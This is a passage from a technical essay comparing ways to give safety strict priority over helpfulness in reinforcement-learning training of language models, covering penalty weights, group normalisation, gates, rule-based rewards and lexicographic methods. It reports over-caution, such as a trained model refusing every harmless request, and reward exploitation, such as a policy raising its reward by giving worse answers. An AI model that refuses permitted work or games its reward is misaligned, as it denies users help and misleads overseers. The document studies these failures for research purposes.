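|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, h = 1 | −1 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Violation, h = 0.2 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| Each compliant response, h = 0.2 | 1 | −0.58 | 0.42 |

The helpful violation gets the highest advantage, even though a summed reward with W = 10 would have put both violations far below the compliant responses. Normalisation expresses both scores in standard deviations, so the original W no longer matters and the developer needs a new weight, w, on the normalised severity score.

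The gap-and-range argument gives this new weight. When severity is 0 or 1 and a group contains both kinds of response, their normalised severities differ by at least 2. The normalised helpfulness of two responses can differ by at most √(2G). Every violation therefore gets a lower advantage than every compliant response if

w > √(G/2),

which is 1.41 for groups of 4 and 2.83 for groups of 16. But the advantage of a violation can still be positive. To rule that out in every mixed group, w must exceed G − 1, or 15 for groups of 16. The worst case is a single compliant response among violations, one of which is much more helpful than the rest. When all the responses violate, no weight helps, because their normalised severity is zero.

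Separate normalisation also magnifies errors when estimated severity is continuous. If all the responses in a group are harmless, the differences in their estimated severity are noise. Normalisation scales this noise to a standard deviation of 1, unless the noise is so small that ε limits the effect. With w = 2.83, the correlation between advantage and helpfulness is then only about 1/3, even if the original errors were tiny. Rounding severity to whole levels before normalising it would avoid this.

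Song and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to care for simulated dementia patients. If a judge finds a safety violation anywhere in a conversation, a veto replaces the advantages of every turn in that conversation with −λ. Because the veto comes after normalisation, it does not shrink the differences among safe conversations, and it still penalises violations when every conversation in the group has one.

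| Training | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

GDPO left far more violations without the veto than with it, which supports keeping safety separate. But the veto also uses a finite weight. Song and colleagues state that violating conversations always get lower advantages than safe ones. Their other advantages come from three rankings of the whole conversation and two of each turn, each contributing between −1 and 1. A safe turn can therefore score as low as −5, so the guarantee requires λ > 5.

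Other methods from 2026 change what happens when two rewards conflict:

- In Kim, Gandhi and colleagues' *DECOMPOSER* (2026), a model turns music files into programs. If a program does not run, both its faithfulness and its readability score become −ρ, so the failure lowers both normalised rewards.
- *GD²PO* (2026) filters out responses whose normalised rewards conflict or nearly cancel. It reports a better overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than GRPO or GDPO. But a helpful violation is exactly such a response, so for a strict priority, filtering could remove the examples that teach it.
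- *CONCUR* (2026) applies the priority directly to each pair of responses in a group, without a multiplier. As an illustration of how comparisons can replace a weight, counting lexicographic wins in the group with W = 100 gives 0, 1, 2 and 3. The normalised advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

A different approach adjusts the weight during training. Girgis and colleagues raise it when violations exceed a target rate and lower it when they fall below. If the developer adds the rewards before normalising, raising the weight soon stops affecting violations and mostly weakens the other signals, so they normalise first. They report better compliance in a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics without a loss of task performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robots, on the grounds that a fixed penalty may still favour an action that succeeds at the task but violates a constraint.

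### Noisy updates and over-caution

Skipping the division by the standard deviation keeps helpfulness differences at full size, but leaves the noise at full size too. In the group with W = 100, the advantages would be −75.4, 24.6, 25.1 and 25.6. If violations occur at random with probability q, they add a standard deviation of

W · √(q(1 − q))

to the rewards. At W = 100 and q = 1%, this is about 10. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.2, the violations add about 50 times as much variation. Estimating the effect of a small improvement in helpfulness as precisely as before then takes about 2,500 times as many responses.

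GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a penalty for one dangerous sentence also lowers the probability of the harmless text around it, such as the greeting and the correct steps. These accidental effects average out over many samples, but a larger penalty requires more samples.

Large penalties can also make a policy over-cautious. The exact optimum assumes that a policy can change the probability of each response separately. A real network generalises, and may not be able to distinguish harmful detailed answers from harmless ones before writing them. If only 1% of its detailed answers are violations, a weight of 100 makes their average penalty 1, which cancels a perfect helpfulness score of 1. The policy then earns more reward by refusing.

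Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe both problems in robot control. They write that large penalty coefficients can amplify errors in the estimated gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, and that badly tuned penalties lead to either overly conservative policies or persistent violations. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of a fixed penalty's size, but in one test they varied how strongly their own method corrects violations. Stronger correction restored safety faster but temporarily lowered reward.

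The dementia-care results give limited evidence of over-caution in a language model. Adding only the veto to GDPO lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72, which Song and colleagues attribute to a more conservative policy. The full method had no such loss, so a strong penalty need not reduce quality if the other rewards are informative enough.

### When violations become rare

A policy learns to avoid violations only from groups that contain them. If it violates once in 1,000 responses, about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses include a violation. If it violates once in 100,000, training with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt produces a violation about once every 12 steps.

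Under GRPO, a larger weight cannot make up for this. When W is large, a single violation in a group of G has an advantage of about −√(G − 1), which is −3.87 for groups of 16. The average push against violations is therefore roughly 3.87·q for that group size, whether W is 100 or a million.

A simplified model shows how far this is from the exact optimum. Suppose training can change only the total probability of a violation, and the KL penalty is a separate term. Training stops changing the policy when the push against violations balances the KL penalty. For rare violations, this happens when

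odds of a violation ≈ starting odds × e^(−√(G−1)/β).

The factor that multiplies the violation rate now depends on the group size instead of W. With β = 1 and groups of 16, it is about 0.02, so a violation rate of 5% falls to about 0.1%. At the exact optimum with W = 100, the factor is 10⁻⁴³.

With a small β, or none, the shortage of samples becomes the main limit. The push is proportional to q, so the log-odds of a violation change more slowly as violations get rarer. In the same model without the KL penalty, q falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Cutting q from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore takes ten times as many steps as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. A real network may do better, because what it learns from one prompt can carry over to others.

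Without normalisation, the average push is W·q, so a larger weight helps on average. But the push comes in rare, very large updates, which bring back the noise. Belouadah and colleagues note that estimates of the safety gradient can become noisy when violations are sparse.

The policy can still learn helpfulness from groups without violations if the training program keeps them. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains a model to judge the safety of AI agents, uses GDPO and keeps any group in which at least one reward varies. For r = h − W·v, this rule would keep groups whose answers tie on severity but differ in helpfulness. Training on many such groups can make violations more common again if the most helpful compliant answers resemble harmful ones. The penalty has no effect on this drift until violations reappear in the samples.

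## Gates, thresholds and vector rewards compared with large weights

A developer can also put safety first without raising W, either by changing the formula that combines severity with helpfulness or by keeping the two scores separate throughout training.

### Paying for helpfulness only when a response is safe

A gate, or conditioned reward, grants lower-level reward only if the higher-level score passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues replace a lower-level reward r₂ with

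r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where r₁ is the reward with priority and t is the threshold. In the running example, a gate that opens only at severity 0 gives

r = h if v = 0, and r = −W·v if v > 0.

With W = 1, responses A and B still score 0.2 and 0.7, while C scores −1 and D scores −2. Every harmless response scores at least 0 and every violation scores below 0, so any positive W ranks every harmless response above every violation. The ordinary sum needed a W above 1 because it still added a violation's helpfulness to its score. The gate differs from the lexicographic order only for violations of equal severity, which tie regardless of helpfulness.

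Those ties can be useful when every response in a group is an equally severe violation. Group normalisation of the ordinary sum would then favour the most helpful violation, whereas the gate gives them all the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

A gate gives a lexicographic order only if the threshold is the highest possible score on level 1. Suppose level 1 is an estimated safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is that score plus a helpfulness score that counts only when safety is at least 0.8. Once the gate is open, safety and helpfulness trade off one for one. A response with safety 0.80 and helpfulness 0.6 therefore gets a reward of 1.40, while a safer response with safety 0.99 and helpfulness 0.3 gets only 1.29.

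The lower-level reward must also never be negative. If helpfulness ranged from −1 to 0, the least helpful safe response would score −1 and, for any W below 1, rank below a severity-1 violation.

Choices under risk still require a large weight. A gamble between B and C has a higher expected reward than a guaranteed A whenever the chance of C is below 0.5/(W + 0.7). This cutoff is 29% at W = 1 and about 0.05% at W = 1,000, almost the same as for the ordinary sum.

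A badly chosen gate can even reverse the order. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), a model writes a plan before it answers, and its base reward, one part of the full reward, depends on both:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 penalty is meant to stop the model from refusing everything without recognising the threat. But when the plan is wrong, the base reward is higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one.

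### GDPO's comparison of gates and weights

Liu and colleagues tested whether a gate works better than a weight in their mathematics task, this time giving correctness priority over the length limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with 0-or-1 rewards for correctness and length, weighting correctness at 1 and length at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They also tried a conditioned length reward, which is 1 only if the answer is short enough and correct.

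| Answer | Sum with length weight 0.5 | Conditioned reward with length weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.5 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

By the gap-and-range rule, any length weight below 1 already gives the right order. Yet lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 moved the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only at 0.25 did this share clearly rise. The gate had a much larger effect:

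| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over the limit | AMC accuracy | AMC over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

The gate raised GDPO's accuracy on three of five problem sets, left it unchanged on one and lowered it by 0.4 points on the other. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy only on AIME, a harder competition than AMC.

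The difference probably arises in groups where every answer is wrong. The ordinary length reward still favours the short answers in these groups, so the policy learns to give short wrong answers to hard problems, whereas the conditioned reward is zero for all of them.

Liu and colleagues write that conditioning forces the model to maximise the prioritised reward first. Their results do not fully support this, since GRPO with the gate was still less accurate on AIME than the untrained model. The experiment also tested weight ratios only up to 4, so it does not show that a gate beats a ratio of 10 or 100. With the gate, however, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of over-long answers, so the gate makes the weight a more predictable control.

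*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also recommends gating the behavioural terms behind correctness, instead of adjusting the weights, when a policy exploits a reward with several parts. In the guide's own project, this stopped the policy from raising its reward by giving worse answers. The gate worked there because the correctness score gave partial credit, so the gate opened on a meaningful fraction of attempts. If almost every attempt fails, the gate stays shut and the policy learns nothing about the behavioural terms. In that case, the guide recommends training on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

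### Switching between two scores

Meta used an earlier design in *Llama 2* (2023), with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Their scores, R_s and R_h, lie between 0 and 1, and the combined score is

R_s if the prompt is tagged as safety-related or R_s < 0.15, and R_h otherwise.

Meta then converted this score to log-odds and standardised it, which does not change the order.

The switch can rank an unsafe response above a safe one. On an untagged prompt, a safe but unhelpful response with R_s = 0.9 and R_h = 0.05 scores 0.05, while an unsafe response with R_s = 0.10 scores 0.10. This happens because the two reward models use the same range of numbers, so a response that passes the threshold can score lower than one that fails. Replacing R_h with 0.15 + 0.85·R_h would fix this, because every response that passed would then score at least 0.15.

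On tagged prompts helpfulness never counts. Responses A and B would be ranked by whatever small difference their safety scores happened to have.

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe responses (recall 0.55), and 11% of the responses it flagged were safe (precision 0.89). If the prompt is untagged, the switch scores a missed response on helpfulness alone.

*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) uses a more recent piecewise reward, with a separate tier for each kind of outcome. The reward is highest for a safe answer with explicit safety reasoning, lower for a safe answer without it, lower still for an unsafe answer with it, and 0 for an unsafe answer without it. As long as the tiers do not overlap, safety has strict priority and the reasoning only breaks ties. A weighted sum could give the same order if the weight on safety were larger than the maximum reward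 for reasoning.

### Fitting weights to a required ranking

OpenAI's rule-based rewards start from the order the designer wants and fit the weights to it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add the rule scores to the score R_rm of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R_tot = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

Each φ is a number that a language model assigns to the response, such as the probability that it contains a refusal or judgmental language. For each prompt, written rules rank four synthetic responses from ideal to unacceptable. If a should rank above b, the pair's loss is

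max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a)),

which is zero only when a scores at least 1 point higher. The max-margin solution sets the same requirement, but here R_rm has a fixed weight of 1, so the rule weights have to outweigh it. If R_rm scores a forbidden answer 4 points above the ideal refusal, the rules must supply a difference of 5.

Like a learned weight ratio, the fitted weights account only for sacrifices no larger than those in the data. A difference of 5 is too small if the policy later finds a forbidden answer that R_rm scores 8 points above the refusal. Mu and colleagues checked their weights on held-out examples before training a policy. The rules greatly reduced ranking errors but did not eliminate them. The error rate counts only comparisons that include the ideal response, so it does not measure how often a forbidden answer outranks a badly worded refusal.

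Researchers judged the trained models on 353 prompts:

| Safety training | Without forbidden content | Without over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages, so it allows trade-offs between them, and the rules scored best on it. If safety had strict priority, the model trained on human comparisons would rank first.

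Mu and colleagues had to correct the human comparisons to get that result. In the first run, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. They traced this to having too few comparisons in which a refusal of a harmless request ranked low. A linear score learns the same fault if the less helpful response wins every comparison in its data.

A later related paper, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), fits a weighted sum of rubric scores to rankings made by the language model to be trained. The rubric has 329 items, but many describe behaviour that rarely or never occurred in the experiments, so the rankings contain little information about those items' weights. This is a serious gap for a safety priority, since the most important violations may also be rare.

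### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different formula, which it had used to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

r = h · s.

A severe or definite violation gets a safety score s of 0, a fully compliant response gets 1, and a borderline violation gets a value in between. A response with s = 0 gets zero reward, however helpful it is. All other safety scores trade off against helpfulness, so a response with safety 0.5 and helpfulness 1 scores 0.5, the same as one with safety 1 and helpfulness 0.5.

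If severities 0, 1 and 2 correspond to safety scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, then A scores 0.2, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0.475. The product ranks C, the workaround that opens other people's accounts, above A, the refusal. If graders judged C to be a definite violation, it would score 0 and the order would be right. But a gamble between B and C would then score higher than a guaranteed A whenever the chance of C was below 71%.

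Raising s to a power k makes safety count for more. Taking logarithms gives

log r = log h + k · log s,

a weighted sum with weight k. If h can be 0, log h has no lower limit, so no k is large enough. If every response had a helpfulness of at least 0.1 and the highest safety score below 1 were 0.5, any k above 3.3 would put fully compliant responses first.

Yuan and colleagues reduce the conflict in another way. Their helpfulness score gives credit for a clear refusal that offers useful alternatives. If naming the help page raised A's helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.5, A would beat C even under the plain product.

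They compared this training with training that rewards correct refusals, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled experiment, the new training made responses safer on dual-use requests (which have both legitimate and harmful uses) and about equally safe on other requests. The experiment did not include a weighted sum or a strict order. The paper describes its aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety policy, but the formula is strict only where s is 0.

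### Learning each level separately

Some reinforcement learning methods never combine the levels into one reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a Q-value for every action in every state. The Q-value is the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking the action. Lexicographic Q-learning keeps a separate table of Q-values for each level and chooses an action as follows:

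1. Find the highest level-1 Q-value and discard every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance τ.
2. Repeat this for each lower level, using only the actions that remain.
3. Choose at random among the actions left at the end.

Sometimes the agent takes a random action instead, to explore. After each action, it updates its estimate for every level i:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Qᵢ(s, a) + α·[ Rᵢ + γᵢ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ],

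where α is the learning rate and s′ is the next state. The maximum covers only actions in s′ that survive the higher levels, so the estimate for helpfulness never relies on an unsafe future action.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
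- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.
- The tolerance is above zero and below the smallest difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state.

The last condition makes sense only if it refers to the smallest non-zero difference. Read literally, it rules out exact ties, since a tie makes the smallest difference zero, and without ties on level 1 the lower levels would never matter.

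### The tolerance needs the same unknown gap

τ must be below g, the smallest non-zero difference on level 1. For example, if τ is 0.01 and two actions have violation probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the agent treats them as tied and takes the more helpful one. g also determines the minimum W. In the example with 20 safeguards, where W had to exceed 1,048,576, τ would have to be below 1/1,048,576. Skalse and colleagues concede that a designer generally cannot know this limit on τ in advance.

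The tolerance τ cannot be zero either, because errors in the Q-values would then break the ties that helpfulness should decide. A workable τ must be larger than the errors but smaller than the gap, just as a workable W must lie within a window.

A tolerance that is too large fails differently from a weight that is too small. With τ = 0.01, the agent accepts an added violation probability of up to 0.01 for any gain in helpfulness, even 0.001. With W = 100, it accepts 0.01 only for a gain of at least 1, and only 0.00001 for a gain of 0.001. But no gain can make the agent exceed the tolerance in a single choice, whereas a large enough gain outweighs the penalty under any finite W.

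Over many choices, small losses add up. For any positive τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on level 1 is at most

τ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this allows a loss of 1, or one whole severity-1 violation. The same bound holds for level 2, but no bound holds for level 3 or below without further assumptions.

A tolerance can also make choices depend on options that the agent does not take. Suppose τ = 0.01 and three actions have these scores:

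| Action | Expected severity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.016 | 0.9 |

The agent discards R because it is more than 0.01 worse than P, and chooses Q. If P becomes unavailable, R is within 0.01 of the best remaining action, so the agent chooses R. Assigning each action a fixed score cannot produce both choices.

Rounding avoids this problem because each action's rounded score is fixed, whatever the alternatives. Skalse and colleagues mention storing Q-values at low precision and using the rounding as the tolerance. But two almost equal severities can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the choice between them is then made at level 1.

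They also suggest letting the tolerance shrink slowly to zero. If it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the agent may permanently discard actions that are truly tied. They expect a slow enough schedule to work in practice but do not prove it.

### A weight that keeps growing

Skalse and colleagues also propose a method for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. It first improves the level-1 objective K₁. It then improves K₂ more slowly, under the constraint that K₁ stays within τ of the value k₁ it has reached. For two levels, it maximises

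K₂ + λ · (K₁ − k₁ + τ),

where λ rises when K₁ falls below the permitted value and otherwise falls towards zero.

In effect, the method still uses a weighted sum, but the weights change during training. If β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates for the two levels, the weight ratio in each update is

β₁/β₂ + λ.

The convergence conditions require β₂ to become negligible compared with β₁, so the ratio β₁/β₂ grows without limit. A growing weight can approach optima that no fixed weight reaches, such as the one on the disk.

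If the single-reward algorithm that the method builds on gets within some error of a local or global optimum, the lexicographic version does the same on each level. The size of the error depends on what the networks can represent. This guarantee is weaker than strict priority, because a policy can give up some level 1 reward, within the allowed error, to gain reward on lower levels.

### Results in simulated tasks

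Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with algorithms that limit risk instead of minimising it. In a grid with unsafe squares, where each step had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network was the safest method but earned no reward. Giving safety strict priority may lead to this result, since random steps make any route near an unsafe square risky. The two lexicographic policy methods were about as safe as two of the competing algorithms and earned more reward.

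In a simulated road junction, every method learned to reach the destination more often but still collided about as often as a random driver. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves on level 2 (reaching the destination) when level 1 (avoiding collisions) is too hard. A designer who put safety first would still have a car that training had made no safer.

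None of these methods guarantees safety while the agent is learning. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points to methods that enforce safety when the agent acts, for instance by removing forbidden actions from its choices. These methods can give safety priority from the start of learning if something can identify the forbidden actions.

### Thresholded lexicographic learning

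A threshold is a fixed standard, while a tolerance is measured from the best available option. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a journey. "Arrive within 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "take at most 20% longer than the fastest route" is a tolerance.

In a thresholded order, every level except the last has a threshold τᵢ. Each score uᵢ on those levels becomes min(uᵢ, τᵢ) before the usual lexicographic comparison. If the highest acceptable expected severity is 0.001, options at 0 and 0.001 tie, and helpfulness decides between them. Above 0.001, any difference in severity takes priority over helpfulness.

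Thresholded Q-learning, which dates back to 1998 work by Gábor and colleagues, is a method for learning policies under thresholded lexicographic orders. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which expresses an action's value in terms of the value of the best action in the next state. This equation does not hold for thresholded orders, so thresholded Q-learning has no general convergence guarantee.

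One known failure occurs when the level-1 reward accumulates over several steps. For example, if a conversation is allowed at most one minor violation, whether the next response is acceptable depends on whether a violation has already occurred, but the Q-value of the current state may not reflect this.

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a maze where the first priority is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad squares. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The step into the goal has a thresholded value of 0.5, the step before it 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the one before that 0.405. Only the last step meets the threshold, so everywhere else the agent pursues the goal and ignores bad squares. Without discounting, every step that leaves the goal reachable has a value of 0.5, so the agent can meet the threshold forever without reaching the goal.

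Tolerances do not solve this in general, because an agent can use the same tolerance at every step to take another detour. Li and Sun (2017) warn in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* that an earlier planning method with tolerances can perform arbitrarily badly on a problem designed to make it fail.

Tercan and Prabhu's own method updates the policy directly to improve the highest-priority objective that is still below its threshold. If the update would harm a higher-priority objective, the method turns the update towards the direction that improves that objective. They prove that small enough updates do not lower the higher-priority objectives when all the objectives are smooth and concave, which is rarely true of neural networks. In the maze where thresholded Q-learning failed, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a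 maze where the level-1 reward accumulated along the path, 7 of 10 did.

When the designer knows every transition probability and the task has a fixed length, this approximation is unnecessary. Li and Sun work backwards from the last step. At each step they keep the actions that are exactly best on level 1, then those among them that are best on level 2, and so on. They prove that the resulting policy is lexicographically optimal. The method needs no weight. It also needs no tolerance in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors on a computer can break ties, so the designer again has to decide how small a difference to ignore.

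### The methods compared

| Method | What the designer must know | What it guarantees | Where it trades levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed large weight | Range of helpfulness and gap in severity, including gaps in risk | The exact order, if the weight exceeds range divided by gap | Whenever a gain in helpfulness exceeds W times the added severity |
| Conditioned reward | A threshold that separates safe from unsafe | Passing responses rank above failing ones, if the lower reward is never negative | Above a threshold below the top score, and under risk |
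| Switch between two scores | Which prompts concern safety, and a threshold | No general priority for safety | When a safe response has a very low helpfulness score |
| Weights fitted to a ranking | The required ranking and examples that cover it | Nothing beyond the fitted examples | When the helpfulness score exceeds what the fit allowed for |
| Product of safety and helpfulness | Which violations deserve a score of 0 | A score of 0 never beats a positive one | At all other safety scores, and under risk |
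| Lexicographic Q-learning | The smallest non-zero difference between Q-values | Convergence to the lexicographic optimum in finite problems | On differences within the tolerance |
| Multi-timescale policy training | Suitable learning-rate schedules | The underlying algorithm's guarantee, on every level | Within that algorithm's error |
| Thresholded Q-learning | An acceptable score for each level but the last | No general convergence | Once a higher level meets its threshold |
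| Updates turned towards higher levels | Thresholds and how cautious to be | No loss on higher levels, for smooth concave objectives and small updates | In the room above each threshold |
| Exact backward planning | All transition probabilities and the length of the task | The lexicographic optimum | Nowhere, in exact arithmetic |
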